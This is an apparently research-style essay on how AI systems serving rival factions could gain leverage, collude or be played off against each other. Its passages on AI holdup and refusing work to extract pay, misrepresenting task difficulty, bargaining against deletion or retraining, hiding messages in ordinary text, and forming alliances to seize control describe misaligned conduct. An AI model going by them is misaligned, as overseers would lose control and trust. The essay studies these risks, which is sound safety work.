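Suppliers that foresee this rent will compete for it in advance. In the simplest two-period model that Farrell and Klemperer describe, the first-period price is below cost by exactly as much as the second-period price is above it. In the example, each supplier would pay A 4 to sign up and charge it 6 the following year. Over the two years A pays a net 2, which is what the help costs to provide. This result holds even if A doesn't foresee the higher price, because the competing sellers do.

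Farrell and Klemperer warn that real markets seldom work so well, and think switching costs are more likely to raise prices than lower them. A supplier may, for example, be unable to pay customers to sign up. If the best it can offer is a free first year, A pays 0 and then 6, and the supplier keeps 4. If A can't switch at all after the first year, it pays 0 and then 40, and the supplier keeps 38.

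The problem is different when a misaligned AI bargains for itself, because the developer offers the introductory discount but the AI makes the later demand. Competition between developers gives A back only the profits the developers expect to make, so they have no reason to offer a discount in return for computing power or autonomy that the AI will later demand for itself.

Farrell and Klemperer cite some evidence that buyers stay with their suppliers. A study of American federal agencies buying mainframe computers in the 1970s found that an agency was likely to buy again from a firm it already used, even after allowing for other reasons to prefer that firm. Another study estimated that changing banks in the Norwegian loan market cost about 4 percent of the loan. These estimates are rough because the studies Farrell and Klemperer review assume that customers ignore the future effects of their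 choices.

How long the dependence lasts depends on what makes switching difficult. If the main difficulty is learning a new system, a faction that has learned to use both X and Y can move between them freely, at least until new versions outdate its knowledge. Transactional difficulties, such as moving data and reconnecting systems, recur with every switch.

A supplier can also make switching harder. Farrell and Klemperer conclude that firms probably make their products incompatible with rivals' too often, because this protects their profits. An AI that writes most of a faction's software could also make switching harder, deliberately or not, by producing systems that only it understands well. If a faction is an alliance whose members need to share data, one member may be unable to leave X until the others do.

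### Why the price rises in an emergency

Suppose 2.70 of A's switching cost of 5 is the expense of retraining staff and testing Y. The rest is the risk of having no AI during the change. If the change takes three weeks and the contest will be decided on some unknown day in the coming year, the expected loss is 40 × 3/52, or about 2.30.

Now suppose A learns that the decision will come within three weeks. Y can't be ready in time, so A loses the full 40 if X stops work, and X can charge 40 instead of 6. A could use Y immediately without testing it, but if an untested Y has only an even chance of working, A would still pay X up to 21 to stay. In either case X can charge more than before, even though there are as many AIs on the market and they are just as good. The Pentagon has had difficulty replacing Anthropic's Claude.

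Urgency has a similar effect in publishing. Klein and colleagues observe that newspapers, which have to come out on time, generally own their presses. Book publishers generally don't, because they can plan ahead and use a press anywhere in the country. Magazines fall in between and tend to sign long-term contracts with printers.

Faction A could sign a contract in advance that fixes X's price for emergencies. This may work against a developer, but enforcement takes time. Klein and colleagues point out that when the owner of a printing press threatens to pull out, the threat can succeed even if it is illegal, because a short stoppage is costly to a newspaper. The owner can also invent breakdowns, which are hard to disprove. A misaligned AI could similarly pretend that a task was harder than it was. Williamson adds that no complex contract can cover every contingency, and that a supplier may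 stop cooperating when the unexpected happens and the stakes are high.

Suppliers often hold back from exploiting an emergency because they want to keep the customer. Suppose X's developer normally earns a rent of 5 a year from A. Charging 40 in an emergency would earn it 34 more than usual, but A would leave afterwards. If the developer expects to keep A for at least another seven years, it does better to charge the usual price. But if the emergency will permanently decide the contest, A may not be a customer next year whatever the developer charges, so the developer has little future rent to lose.

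A faction can protect itself by keeping a second AI trained and tested. If emergencies occur one year in four, and X would then charge 39 above cost, a ready replacement saves A an average of nearly 10 a year in emergencies alone. The second AI may therefore be worth paying for even if it does no useful work in ordinary years.

### What the AI has to lose

The supplier can be held up too. Suppose X's developer has spent 10 adapting X to A's systems, and the adapted version is useless to anyone else. The developer will now accept any price above its running cost of 1, so A can try to pay much less than it promised. Each can then threaten the other, and the outcome depends on which could better withstand a breakdown of the deal.

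In an emergency A has little time, but X's position will also weaken soon, because A can prepare a replacement once the danger passes. X may therefore never have another chance to demand 40. If X refuses to help and A is defeated, X loses its only customer.

A misaligned AI may have more at stake than a fee. Suppose X expects B to delete it if B wins, and counts deletion as a loss of 30. Without X's help, A's chance of winning falls from 50 to 10 percent, so refusing would add 12 to X's expected loss. X would pay up to 11 to be allowed to help rather than have no deal. If A knows this and they split the gain equally, X gets 14.50 instead of 20.50. A can also threaten to shut X down or retrain it, though A would lose X's help in the meantime.

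Williamson, and Klein and colleagues, both expect a buyer that depends heavily on specific assets to acquire them. A government could take over X's developer or build its own AI, and would then have no developer to bargain with. The AI itself might still have leverage. Klein and colleagues note that an owner can fire an employee who neglects a machine, but may still be vulnerable to one whose special skills are needed to operate it. A misaligned AI would be in the skilled employee's position whoever owned it.

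### Replaceable AIs, indispensable AI

Now suppose that switching is free and the AIs compete openly, so each can charge only 1. A faction that gives up AI while its rival keeps it still loses 40. The table compares what each AI can charge with what a faction would lose, before fees, if it alone gave up AI.

| | Most a faction pays its AI | Loss from giving up AI alone |
|---|---|---|
| One AI open to both sides | 40 | 40 |
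| One AI tied to each side | 40 | 40 |
| Several AIs, switching cost of 5 | 6 | 40 |
| Several AIs, free switching | 1 | 40 |

Competition lowers how much the AIs can charge, but it does not make the factions less dependent on having one. It may make them more dependent, because they can use cheaper AI for more tasks.

Rivalry gives each faction a further reason to use more of it. Suppose A's AI recommends actions and an officer approves them. Letting the AI act without approval is faster and would raise A's chance of winning from 50 to 55 percent if B kept its own officers in place. A counts the loss of control as a cost of 2. The results for each faction, leaving out fees, are:

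| | B removes approval | B keeps approval |
|---|---|---|
| A removes approval | A 48, B 48 | A 53, B 45 |
| A keeps approval | A 45, B 53 | A 50, B 50 |

Whatever B does, A is 3 better off removing the approval step, and the same is true for B. Both end with 48 when they could have had 50. If they repeat the choice for ten different tasks, each loses 20 in control and neither gains an advantage over the other.

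After years of this, A's officers may no longer be able to do the work themselves. Suppose A would then have only a 2 percent chance of winning without AI. If A alone gave up AI, it would lose 48 instead of 40. The AIs still undercut each other, and each still earns about 1. If A has become better at replacing one AI with another, X may have less leverage than before, even though AI systems together now make far more of A's decisions.

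### Loss of control without a takeover

The most developed account of this process, *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025), concerns whole societies. It argues that humans could permanently lose control of their future even if AI capabilities never jump suddenly and AIs never coordinate to seize power. Economies, states and cultures now serve people fairly well, partly because people vote and choose what to buy. But the paper puts more weight on the fact that these systems can't function without human work. Wages make up about 60 percent of American national income, and consumer spending is about 70 percent of it.

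If AI replaces most human work, wages largely disappear and people have less to spend. A state funded by taxes on AI profits has less reason to care what its citizens want. Companies that insist on close human oversight lose business to those that don't. People also stop learning skills that they expect AI to take over, which makes the change harder to reverse. A government might try to protect human workers, but companies that profit from replacing them can use those profits to influence government and public opinion.

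In the milder outcome Kulveit and colleagues describe, people stay rich but direct a shrinking share of the economy. In the more severe one, AI systems outbid them for land, energy and raw materials until many people can't afford necessities. They argue that making each AI do what its designers intend would not be enough to prevent this, and they say nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping it.

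Critch (2021), in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, had told a similar story about companies. In his "production web", several firms sell software that does most of a manager's job. Companies that don't use it fall behind. The automated companies trade mainly with each other, and their human workers leave with generous severance pay. Goods are so cheap and plentiful that regulators can't show any harm. By the time people realise that the companies are pursuing goals incompatible with human survival, people depend on the companies too much to shut them down.

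Critch then changes who does what. In one version, engineers lose their jobs before managers do. In another, banks automate to keep up, and countries with strict rules either relax them or decline. The ending is the same each time, because companies are still competing to produce more. He calls this a "robust agent-agnostic process", which tends to reach the same result whichever people, firms or AIs carry out the steps. Fixing or shutting down one AI may therefore achieve little unless something also reduces the competitive pressure.

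His military examples are closer to the two-faction case. In one, two countries each build an AI system to detect attacks and set it to retaliate automatically. One system malfunctions and starts a war that kills everyone. Putting humans in charge of retaliation doesn't help if they have public orders to act on what the system reports. In a slower version, each side reluctantly builds more and more lethal robots until nobody is left. Neither story requires the AIs to want anything or to cooperate.

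These scenarios show at most that such an outcome is possible. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) also treats gradual loss of control as a risk with no single culprit or defining event. It concludes that much of the remedy is to manage how society adopts AI and to make sure people's needs are still met.

### Replies to the gradual account

The fullest reply, *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, accepts that most people could lose power but doubts that everyone would. People who own capital would still receive income from it when wages disappeared, and AIs could invest for them. If AIs earned wages, competition from new copies might drive those wages down to the cost of running an AI, much as undercutting drives prices down to cost in Bertrand's model. Governments could also tax what was left. The likely result would be that a few humans held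 great power, which is dangerous but different from humanity as a whole losing control.

Competition doesn't obviously require owners to give up their property either. An owner can let an AI run a company unsupervised and still collect the profits, if the AI does what the owner wants. The handover may then even be an improvement, since AI could be wiser and less selfish than the people it replaces. In the approval example, this would turn A's loss of 2 into a gain. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* therefore attributes most of the danger to misaligned AI or to humans seizing power. Its guess is that either is about ten times as likely to cause a catastrophe as a scenario in which alignment succeeds but all humans still lose control.

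The author also expects the leaders of a few countries and AI companies to see the danger and agree to avoid it. They would have truthful AI advisers and deal with each other repeatedly, so each could punish the others for breaking an agreement. In the approval example, a faction that cheats gains 3 once and then loses 2 in every later round, so after two more rounds it has lost more than it gained.

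This argument is stronger for trade than for a contest that one side can win outright. If A wins during the round in which it cheats, there may be no later rounds. A would also have to notice that B had stopped requiring its officers' approval, which may be hard to see from outside. An agreement to limit AI is most plausible where both sides expect to survive and can inspect each other.

Critch's story has its own weak points. One reviewer of his post, who otherwise admired it, objected that companies don't always adopt the most efficient method, since large ones can stay inefficient for a long time and customers may object to automation. Another reviewer thought that AIs with their own goals were the bigger danger and that the focus on structure was a distraction. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises gradual scenarios, including Kulveit and colleagues', for assuming that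 AI progress will continue without interruption. If progress stalled for a decade, people might keep enough skills and institutions to reverse their dependence.

### Power that AIs hold only as a group

Because competing AIs can replace each other, none of them can use what they are worth as a group to raise its own price.

A faction that depends on rival AIs as a group can still be hurt if they all behave alike. Suppose A can turn to any of three AIs, and each has a 10 percent chance of refusing an order that A needs to give but B doesn't. If the refusals are independent, all three refuse only once in a thousand cases, and A's expected loss is 0.04. If similar training has given the AIs a shared trait that makes them either all refuse or all comply, the expected loss is 4.

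AIs that all insist on the same concession, such as a promise not to be retrained, can likewise win it from both factions without communicating with each other.

A group can also gain influence because others need it. An employer can usually replace one worker, but a country that needs its workers as a whole has a reason to keep them healthy and educated. By the reasoning of Kulveit and colleagues, humans would lose this protection as AI took over their work. Factions that need AI might then protect its chips and electricity supply before any AI asked them to. The strength of this effect is hard to judge, because workers have also gained influence by voting, striking and forming unions. More chips would help an AI pursue its own goals only if it had such goals and could use the chips for them.

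In the contest itself, each faction needs AI only because the other side has it, so both would be slightly better off if every AI stopped working. That changes if the factions also come to rely on AI for power grids, hospitals and food supplies. Suppose losing those services would reduce the prize from 100 to 60. Each faction would then get 30 instead of 50, so the AIs could demand up to 20 from each faction to keep working, but only if they all refused to work at once.

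## When an alliance between AIs on opposing sides would hold

To jointly refuse to work, or to all charge the same high price, AIs need an agreement that each will keep even when it would gain from breaking it. Economists call such agreements between firms collusion. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025), a report for the Cooperative AI Foundation, describes collusion as cooperation, usually secret, that benefits some parties and harms others. The report uses "AI collusion" for any cooperation between AI systems that people don't want. This includes cooperation between simple trading programs that may not intend anything, conduct that no law yet forbids, and cases where AIs have no reason to compete because they share a goal that people would reject.

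AIs serving opposing factions could fix prices or form an alliance to take control from both factions. A supplier that has agreed to fix prices can always gain for a while by undercutting the others, but a member of such an alliance has a reason to leave only if it expects to get more elsewhere.

### Holding the price at 40

Suppose the suppliers of X and Y, which may be developers or the AIs themselves, agree to charge 40 and take one faction each. Ignoring the running cost of 1, each supplier collects 40 a round. If Y's supplier charges slightly less, it wins both factions and collects almost 80 that round. X's supplier then stops cooperating and the price falls to the running cost for good, so Y's supplier makes no profit afterwards.

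Whether this is worthwhile for Y depends on its discount factor, δ, which is the value today of 1 due in the next round. If δ is 0.9, a payment of 40 next round is worth 36 now. Staying loyal for ever is worth

40 + 40δ + 40δ² + … = 40 / (1 − δ)

and cheating is worth 80. Loyalty is at least as good when 1 − δ is no more than 1/2, so δ must be at least 1/2. With n suppliers, each gets 80/n by staying loyal, but a cheat still gets 80. The condition becomes δ ≥ 1 − 1/n.

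*The Economics of Tacit Collusion* (Ivaldi, Jullien and colleagues, 2003), a report for the European Commission, derives the same thresholds. If δ is 0.6, two suppliers can hold the price at 40, but three will compete it down to cost. A third supplier made no difference in Bertrand's model, but it may bring the price down when suppliers can collude.

If δ reflected only an interest rate of 5 percent a year, as many as 21 suppliers could keep the agreement. In practice a supplier must also consider whether it will still have the business next year. If there is an even chance each round that a newcomer will enter and sell at cost, two suppliers need a δ of 2/3. A supplier that expects a better model to displace it soon has less to lose by cheating now. Growth lowers the δ that two suppliers need, to 1/4 if the factions' spending on AI doubled every round, although a market growing that fast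 would also attract newcomers.

Under these conditions, a high price can last, but Ivaldi and colleagues point out that theory is little help in predicting whether firms will arrive at one. Firms may not need to talk to each other to do so. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid, 2026) cites simulations in which simple pricing programs learned to keep prices high without communicating.

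### The deciding round

When the contest might end in any round, a supplier has to multiply δ by the chance that the contest continues. Suppose δ is 0.95. If the contest has a 10 percent chance of ending this year, the product is about 0.86 and two suppliers can easily keep their agreement. If the chance is 50 percent, the product is 0.475 and they can't keep it.

If everyone knows that this round is the last, X can't punish Y later. Playing more rounds doesn't help if their number is fixed in advance. Both suppliers will cheat in the last round whatever happens before it, so neither loses anything by cheating in the second-to-last, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round.

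Suppliers that also sell in another market can avoid this problem. Suppose each earns 6 a year from civilian customers at a price they jointly keep high, and δ is 0.9. If Y undercuts X in both markets during the deciding year, it gains 46 at once but loses 6 from civilian customers in every later year. That loss is worth 54 today, so Y does better by keeping to the agreement. Developers could be in this position if the civilian market survives the contest, but a misaligned AI that wants something only the winner can grant is less likely to be.

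When a contest decides a great deal, the factions will pay more than usual for a supplier's help. Rotemberg and Saloner (1984), in *A Supergame-Theoretic Model of Business Cycles and Price Wars During Booms*, showed that high demand increases what a supplier can gain now by cheating but not what it stands to lose later. Suppose δ is 0.6, so a supplier's future income of 40 a round is worth 60 today. In an ordinary round, cheating gains 40, which is less than the 60 it would lose. If the prize doubles for one round, the factions will pay up to 80 each, and cheating at that price gains 80. The suppliers can then keep their agreement only by charging each faction no more than 60. Rotemberg and Saloner point to price wars among American railroads in the 1880s and carmakers in the 1950s, which broke out when demand was high.

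Buyers can deliberately make collusion harder by placing larger, less frequent orders. Ivaldi and colleagues report that the American government has bought vaccines in bulk, which makes each order larger and the next one more distant. If δ is 0.9 a year, two suppliers can hold their price when the factions buy every six years but not when they buy every seven. A seven-year contract, however, gives a faction plenty of time to become dependent on its supplier.

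### Secret discounts and bad luck

Stigler (1964), in *A Theory of Oligopoly*, argued that a cartel's main difficulty is detecting members who secretly cut their prices. If rivals have a 1 percent chance of hearing about any one discount, a seller that gives discounts to 100 customers has a 63 percent chance of being caught, while a seller that gives them to two customers has a 2 percent chance. Stigler therefore expected collusion to work better against many small buyers than against a few large ones. Two human factions would resemble a few large buyers, so his argument suggests that an alliance between their AIs would be hard to maintain.

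But a seller can also infer a discount from the loss of a customer. If A switched from X to Y, X would know that the agreement had broken down. Stigler thought that assigning each buyer to one seller was one of the best ways to prevent secret discounts, and opposing factions do this for the AIs when each insists on having its own. He also observed that governments help cartels by publishing the bids they receive, so military secrecy over prices would make an agreement harder to police.

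The loss of a customer may also have an innocent cause. In the model in *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information* (Green and Porter, 1984), colluding firms see the market price but not how much their rivals produce, so weak demand looks like cheating. They respond to any sharp fall in the price by competing normally for a while, even though they all know that nobody has cheated, because ignoring low prices would make cheating safe.

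Ivaldi and colleagues give a simpler version that fits the two suppliers. Suppose there is a one-in-five chance each round that the factions buy nothing, and neither supplier can see the other's sales. If X sells nothing, it can't tell whether the factions stayed away or Y sold to both. With a δ of 0.9, X and Y have to fight a two-round price war each time one of them sells nothing, to deter cheating. Even if neither ever cheated, they would spend an average of two rounds in seven in a price war.

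An agreement to limit effort would have the same problem. X and Y might agree to hold back so that the contest drags on and both factions keep paying. If A then loses a battle, X can't tell whether Y broke the agreement or B was lucky, and this gets harder to tell as luck plays a larger part.

### What it takes to win over one ally

Now suppose that X and Y are misaligned and bargain for themselves. X works for A and Y for B, and they plan to take control from both factions and split the prize of 100 equally. X thinks the plan has a 60 percent chance of success and expects nothing if it fails. The factions offer X a reward for exposing it. X will stay in the alliance if

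q × s ≥ r × w

where q is the chance that the alliance succeeds, s is X's share, r is the chance that the humans keep their promise and w is the promised reward.

Staying is worth 0.6 × 50 = 30 to X. If the reward for leaving is 40 and X thinks there is a 70 percent chance of getting it, the offer is worth 28 and X stays. If X puts the chance at 80 percent, the same offer is worth 32 and X leaves. The factions can therefore break up the alliance by becoming more trustworthy, without promising a larger reward.

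X also has to trust Y, because once they have taken control and have no other rivals, Y may try to take everything. If X thinks it has only an 80 percent chance of receiving its half, staying in the alliance is worth 24, less than either human offer. Adding allies lowers the value of staying unless they greatly improve the odds of success. With four AIs, each share is 25, and staying is worth only 15 if the chance of success is still 60 percent. A larger alliance also gives the factions more AIs to approach with offers.

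With the alliance in place, each faction expects only 20, because there is a 40 percent chance that the plan fails and they return to an even contest. If A pays the whole reward out of its own share and keeps its promise 80 percent of the time, it expects 50 − 32 = 18, slightly less than if it left the alliance alone. If the factions split the cost, each expects 34. The two enemies may therefore have to pay jointly to stop their AIs from cooperating.

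They need to win over only one AI, so they can promise the reward to whichever comes forward first. If both do, each has an even chance of being first. With an offer worth 32, the AIs face these choices:

| | Y stays | Y confesses |
|---|---|---|
| X stays | X 30, Y 30 | X 0, Y 32 |
| X confesses | X 32, Y 0 | X 16, Y 16 |

This is another prisoner's dilemma, this time between the AIs. With an offer worth only 28, X prefers to stay, but only if it is at least 87.5 percent sure that Y will too, because staying alone leaves it with nothing.

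### What could replace trust between AIs

The simplest substitute for trust is for each AI to need the other. Suppose that after the takeover X controls the power stations and Y controls the chip factories. Y would gain little by seizing X's half, since X could cut off Y's electricity. This works only until one of them learns to do the other's job or builds something that can, which a very capable AI might do quickly.

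AIs might also be able to read each other's code. In 2004 the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz proposed program equilibrium. Each player submits a program that reads the other's before it acts, and the programs are in equilibrium if neither player could gain by submitting a different one. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with Tennenholtz's CliqueBot, which cooperates if the other program is identical to itself and otherwise defects. If X and Y both submit it in the game above, both stay and get 30. If Y submits anything else, X's program confesses and Y gets at most 16, so cooperation is stable even though they play only once.

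CliqueBot is fragile because, as *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) points out, two such programs would defect against each other if one were written in C++ and the other in Python. A more robust program, DupocBot, searches for a proof, up to a set length, that the other program will cooperate with it, and defects if it finds none. Two DupocBots seem stuck, since each will cooperate only after proving that the other will.

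A theorem by the logician Martin Löb solves this problem. Roughly, if you can prove that a proof of some statement would make it true, you can prove the statement. A proof that both programs cooperate would make them cooperate, because each would find it and act on it. By Löb's theorem, such a proof exists, and both programs find it if they can search for long enough.

Programs can also simulate each other instead of proving anything. Each cooperates outright with a small probability, say 5 percent, and otherwise simulates the other and copies its choice. The other may simulate the first in turn, but after an average of 20 steps one of them cooperates outright and the chain ends. With three AIs, each program has two others to simulate, so each simulation starts an average of 1.9 more and the number keeps growing. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2024) calls this a "hydra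 of simulations".

All of this requires X to know that the code it reads is the code Y is running, and that B won't retrain Y the next day. Opposing factions also have strong reasons to hide their models from each other. Even with full access, X would find billions of trained numbers, and nobody can currently prove from them how a model would respond to a bribe.

Partial knowledge of each other may still help AIs cooperate. Duclaux and colleagues also studied programs that receive only limited information about their opponent. An AI might be in a similar position if it could question another AI without seeing inside it, or knew only that they belonged to the same model family. In the prisoner's dilemma experiments, more information made more cooperation possible and helped cooperative programs spread. The programs were far simpler than an AI model, so the experiments are better evidence that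 information helps cooperation than of how much it helps.

Near-identical copies might cooperate without reading anything. Hammond and colleagues describe an argument that Douglas Hofstadter called superrationality: an agent facing a close copy of itself can expect the copy to make the same choice, so it should make the choice it wants both to make. Suppose X thinks that Y will match its choice with probability c. From the table above, staying is worth 30c and confessing is worth 16c + 32(1 − c), so staying is better if c is above about 0.7.

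Many decision theorists reject this reasoning because X's choice doesn't cause Y's. Whatever Y does, X gets more by confessing. An alliance of copies therefore depends on how they reason as well as how similar they are. Copies that work for opposing factions can also come to behave differently, because they receive different instructions and offers. Copies that share a goal don't need superrationality, because they bargain as a single party.

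Finally, X and Y could build a third AI to divide the prize and punish whichever of them broke the agreement. Stigler considered merger the most complete form of collusion, and handing control to a joint successor would be close to a merger. If the third AI raised X's confidence in receiving its half from 80 to 95 percent, staying in the alliance would be worth 28.5 instead of 24, slightly more than the human offer, which is worth 28. But X and Y would have to build the third AI without either faction noticing, and each would need to check that the other had not given it a hidden loyalty. They would also still have to trust each other until it was ready.

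### Rewards for the first to confess

Competition authorities already use a race like the one between X and Y against cartels, through leniency policies. American policy guarantees that the first firm to confess will escape criminal prosecution. In the European truck cartel, which ended with fines of €2.93 billion in 2016, the manufacturer MAN revealed the scheme and avoided a fine of about €1.2 billion. Other manufacturers that cooperated got smaller reductions, which depended partly on how early they did so.

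Idowu and colleagues propose the same for AI agents. The first agent to abandon a collusive scheme and hand over its records would escape punishment and keep or improve its rewards, while agents that confessed later would earn less. They also suggest bounties for AIs that report collusion by others.

Leniency works by combining a reward with a threat. Suppose the factions will delete any AI they catch in the plot, and X counts deletion as a loss of 20. Since the plan has a 40 percent chance of failing, staying in the alliance is now worth 22 instead of 30, and an offer worth 28 is enough to break it. But this assumes that X is safe after confessing. If there is a 30 percent chance that the factions will break their promise and delete X anyway, confessing is also worth only 22. A harsher threat may therefore achieve little unless a confessing AI is surer of its immunity than of its reward.

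For price-fixing, Idowu and colleagues describe a rule that Banerjee proposed in 2023. It guarantees the income of the first supplier to cut its price, but pays out only if the others retaliate. With a δ of 0.9, Y would normally gain 40 by cheating and lose future income worth 360. If the guarantee covers that loss, Y gains 40 and loses nothing. X can reason the same way, so both cut their prices at once and the guarantee costs nothing. This works only if the suppliers believe the factions could pay.

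Several features of AI make leniency less reliable. Developers can easily copy, modify or reset an AI, so it may be unclear which system to punish or reward. An AI that learned to collude through training may not recognize its behavior as collusion, and so would have nothing to confess. AIs might also take turns colluding and confessing to collect the rewards.

False reports are a particular danger between enemies. If X tells B that Y is disloyal and B shuts Y down, A's chance of winning rises from 50 to 90 percent. A would benefit from such a report whether or not it was true, so B has good reason to doubt it. A human informant can produce emails and documents, but X may be able to offer only its own account or internal data that B's experts can't interpret.

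## The debate over whether rival AIs would side with each other or with humans

An AI in an alliance has to decide whether to believe its allies' promises or a human offer. Some writers on AI risk expect superhuman AIs to reach agreements that humans cannot join or break up. Others think humans could prevent such agreements through careful design, or offer the AIs better terms. Nobody has seen a superhuman AI make this choice, so both sides argue from game theory, history and invented scenarios.

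### Agreements closed to humans

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers to warn that AI could wipe out humanity, gives the pessimistic view in *AGI Ruin*. He imagines humans sharing the world with twenty superintelligences that have different goals, and thinks the obvious outcome is that the superintelligences cooperate with each other and leave humans out. He argues that humans can't take part because they can't reliably work out what a superintelligence's code will make it do.

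In *A Common-Sense Case For Mutually-Misaligned AGIs Allying Against Humans*, Thane Ruthenis uses similar reasoning to argue against a plan to set AIs against each other. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI with abilities about as broad as a person's.) The plan assumes that AIs whose goals conflict with ours will also have goals that conflict with each other's, so each might report the others' misconduct. Ruthenis answers that they would still share an interest in removing human control, because humans hold the resources they all want.

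He describes several ways they could agree to do so. Good reasoners tend to reach the same conclusions from the same facts, so one superintelligence might predict another by examining its own thinking, and the two could keep a bargain they had never discussed. This extends the superrationality argument from close copies to AIs that started out different. The AIs could also communicate by hiding messages in ordinary text. Once humans were out of the way, they could build a successor whose goals were a weighted mix of their own and hand everything to it. Humans couldn't safely join that arrangement because they couldn't check the successor's goals. If they could, they would also be able to build an AI that shared their values, so they wouldn't need the arrangement.

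Ruthenis thinks a simpler argument is enough, namely that powerful parties negotiate with each other far more often than with weak ones. He imagines a member of a pre-industrial tribe who tries to act as kingmaker between two industrial nations that hate each other. The tribesman offers to lead one nation's men into a trap in return for the other's protection. The offer is good, but the two nations meet many times before he sees either of them again. The nation he approached hints at his offer to gain an advantage in other talks, which makes its rival suspicious and the trap harder to set. The rival then makes a better offer than his, and the two nations divide his land.

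The alliance between X and Y in the last section shows how much those extra meetings could matter. X expects 30 from staying, and the factions offer it a reward worth 32 for exposing the plan. If Y hears of this in time, it can raise X's share of the prize from 50 to 55, which makes staying worth 33. The factions can prevent this by making the same offer to both AIs. Each would then need at least 32 to stay, or 64 in total, but the plan is worth only 60.

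A commenter on Ruthenis's essay objected that colonial powers, unlike the nations in his story, raced each other for territory and fought over it, and that native peoples took sides. The Cherokee fared much better than the Pequot or the Susquehannock, and the commenter thought their choice of allies had mattered. Ruthenis asked how often taking sides had left the colonised better off, and the commenter didn't claim that it usually had. Colonial history is therefore poor evidence that strong rivals will ally, but it suggests that the weaker party can lose even when those rivals fight each other.

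### Making collusion difficult by design

Another commenter thought Ruthenis had misjudged how people would run these AIs. Large software systems often consist of services that receive a short request, answer it and keep no memory of it. A superintelligence run this way would have little opportunity to conspire. It might check a hospital patient's treatment plan and, milliseconds later, the stability of a building, without knowing who had asked or whether anyone was watching.

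Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his early work on nanotechnology, makes a more general argument of this kind. He says collusion is easiest among a few similar AIs that can talk freely and watch each other's decisions over time, and that designers can choose the opposite conditions. Some AIs could propose answers while others, with different training and opposing goals, look for faults in them. Each would see only what its task required, and any one of them could expose a deception.

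Suppose twenty AIs review a dishonest plan and each has a 5 percent chance of reporting it. The chance that at least one reports it is 64 percent if they decide independently, but only 5 percent if they are copies that always decide alike. Drexler accepts that designers should sometimes count any number of copies as a single source of information.

He claims only that some arrangements would make collusion between AIs very difficult, not that AIs will never collude. He also complains that researchers have neglected these arrangements because they assume collusion is inevitable. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, had remarked in 2015 that the case for inevitable collusion relied on many unstated assumptions.

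One critic replied that twenty entities much cleverer than their designers would probably find a way to cooperate if it benefited them all. Drexler thought this too vague to rule out a whole approach. The critic accepted that weaker AIs might fail to cooperate, but asked how those AIs would stop stronger ones from destroying the world six months later. Drexler would use the weaker AIs to design and test physical defences in advance, so that stronger AIs could plan an attack but achieve little. The critic still preferred to build one AI that thought only about a single engineering problem, because AIs that police each other have to become good at thinking about deception.

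Other objections were more practical. Language models learn from much the same text, so they know many of the same things, and a single large model may outperform a group of specialists. Drexler answered that each objection weakened only one of several safeguards. Another commenter observed that dictators keep their inner circles small because large ones are harder to control. Drexler thought larger conspiracies were still more likely to include a defector.

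Two factions in a contest would meet only some of Drexler's conditions. Their AIs have opposing tasks, and both factions would try to stop them from communicating. But there may be only two AIs, and an AI that runs a military campaign needs memory and some freedom to act, so each could learn how the other behaves. No single designer controls both sides, so a faction acting alone can at most divide its own work among several different AIs.

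### When some of the AIs are aligned

An aligned AI wouldn't need a reward for exposing the others. The philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein argue in a draft paper on the "polarity problem" that this makes several superintelligences safer than one. Suppose each has a 10 percent chance of being aligned with humanity. If only one takes over, humans have a 10 percent chance of a good outcome. If many coexist, about a tenth of them will side with humans. Even if most AIs are misaligned, humans might have influence as members of a coalition, as small states do.

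If each of twenty AIs independently had a 10 percent chance of being aligned, there would be an 88 percent chance that at least one was. But if only two were aligned, the other eighteen could still unite against them. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein say humans are safe if a "critical mass" of the AIs is aligned. They also warn that AIs that kept fighting each other might kill humans as bystanders, in which case it could be safer to gamble on a single AI.

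Several AIs may not coexist for long. In the simplest of Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's models, the first AI eliminates the second if

attack time < lag + defence time

where the lag is how far the second AI is behind the first. Suppose the lag is 15 days, an attack takes 30 days to prepare and a defence takes 3. The second AI is ready on day 18 and survives. If the lag is 60 days and an attack takes only 6, the first AI strikes long before the second could defend itself. A lead of two months could then leave both factions with only one AI to turn to.

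### Whose promises are worth more

The scenario *AI 2027*, which Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and others published in April 2025, led to a detailed argument about whether AIs would betray each other. In one of its two endings, companies keep racing and an AI called Consensus-1 takes over the world and kills everyone. Vitalik Buterin, a founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, replied that people could defend themselves better than the scenario depicts, using air filters, secure computers and personal AIs loyal to their owners.

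Kokotajlo (2025), in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, objected that by then the only AIs able to build such defences might be misaligned. The researcher Abram Demski added that even if there were hundreds of AI companies, they would use similar methods and data. Tom Davidson, another researcher, was more hopeful about a world in which just one company solved alignment. Lukas Finnveden replied that if nobody solved it, several misaligned superintelligences would probably cooperate to overthrow humanity and divide what they took.

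One commenter suggested that an AI might do better by helping humans defeat the other AIs in return for perhaps 80 percent of all future resources. If three AIs allied instead, each would get a third. Even if that alliance were certain to win, an AI that wanted as much as possible should prefer the human offer if it thought it had more than about a 42 percent chance of receiving the 80 percent. Ruthenis answered that humans couldn't enforce such a deal, and that a superintelligence could sabotage any tool it gave them for checking its conduct. Finnveden agreed that an alliance of AIs wasn't certain, but doubted that humanity would credibly offer so much.

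Davidson then asked why misaligned AIs would work with each other when any one of them could expose the rest to humans. Finnveden thought the AIs would find a way to communicate. Davidson replied that this would at best put them level with humans, who can communicate with AIs openly. Ruthenis's story of the two nations suggests otherwise, since AIs could exchange many more offers in the same time.

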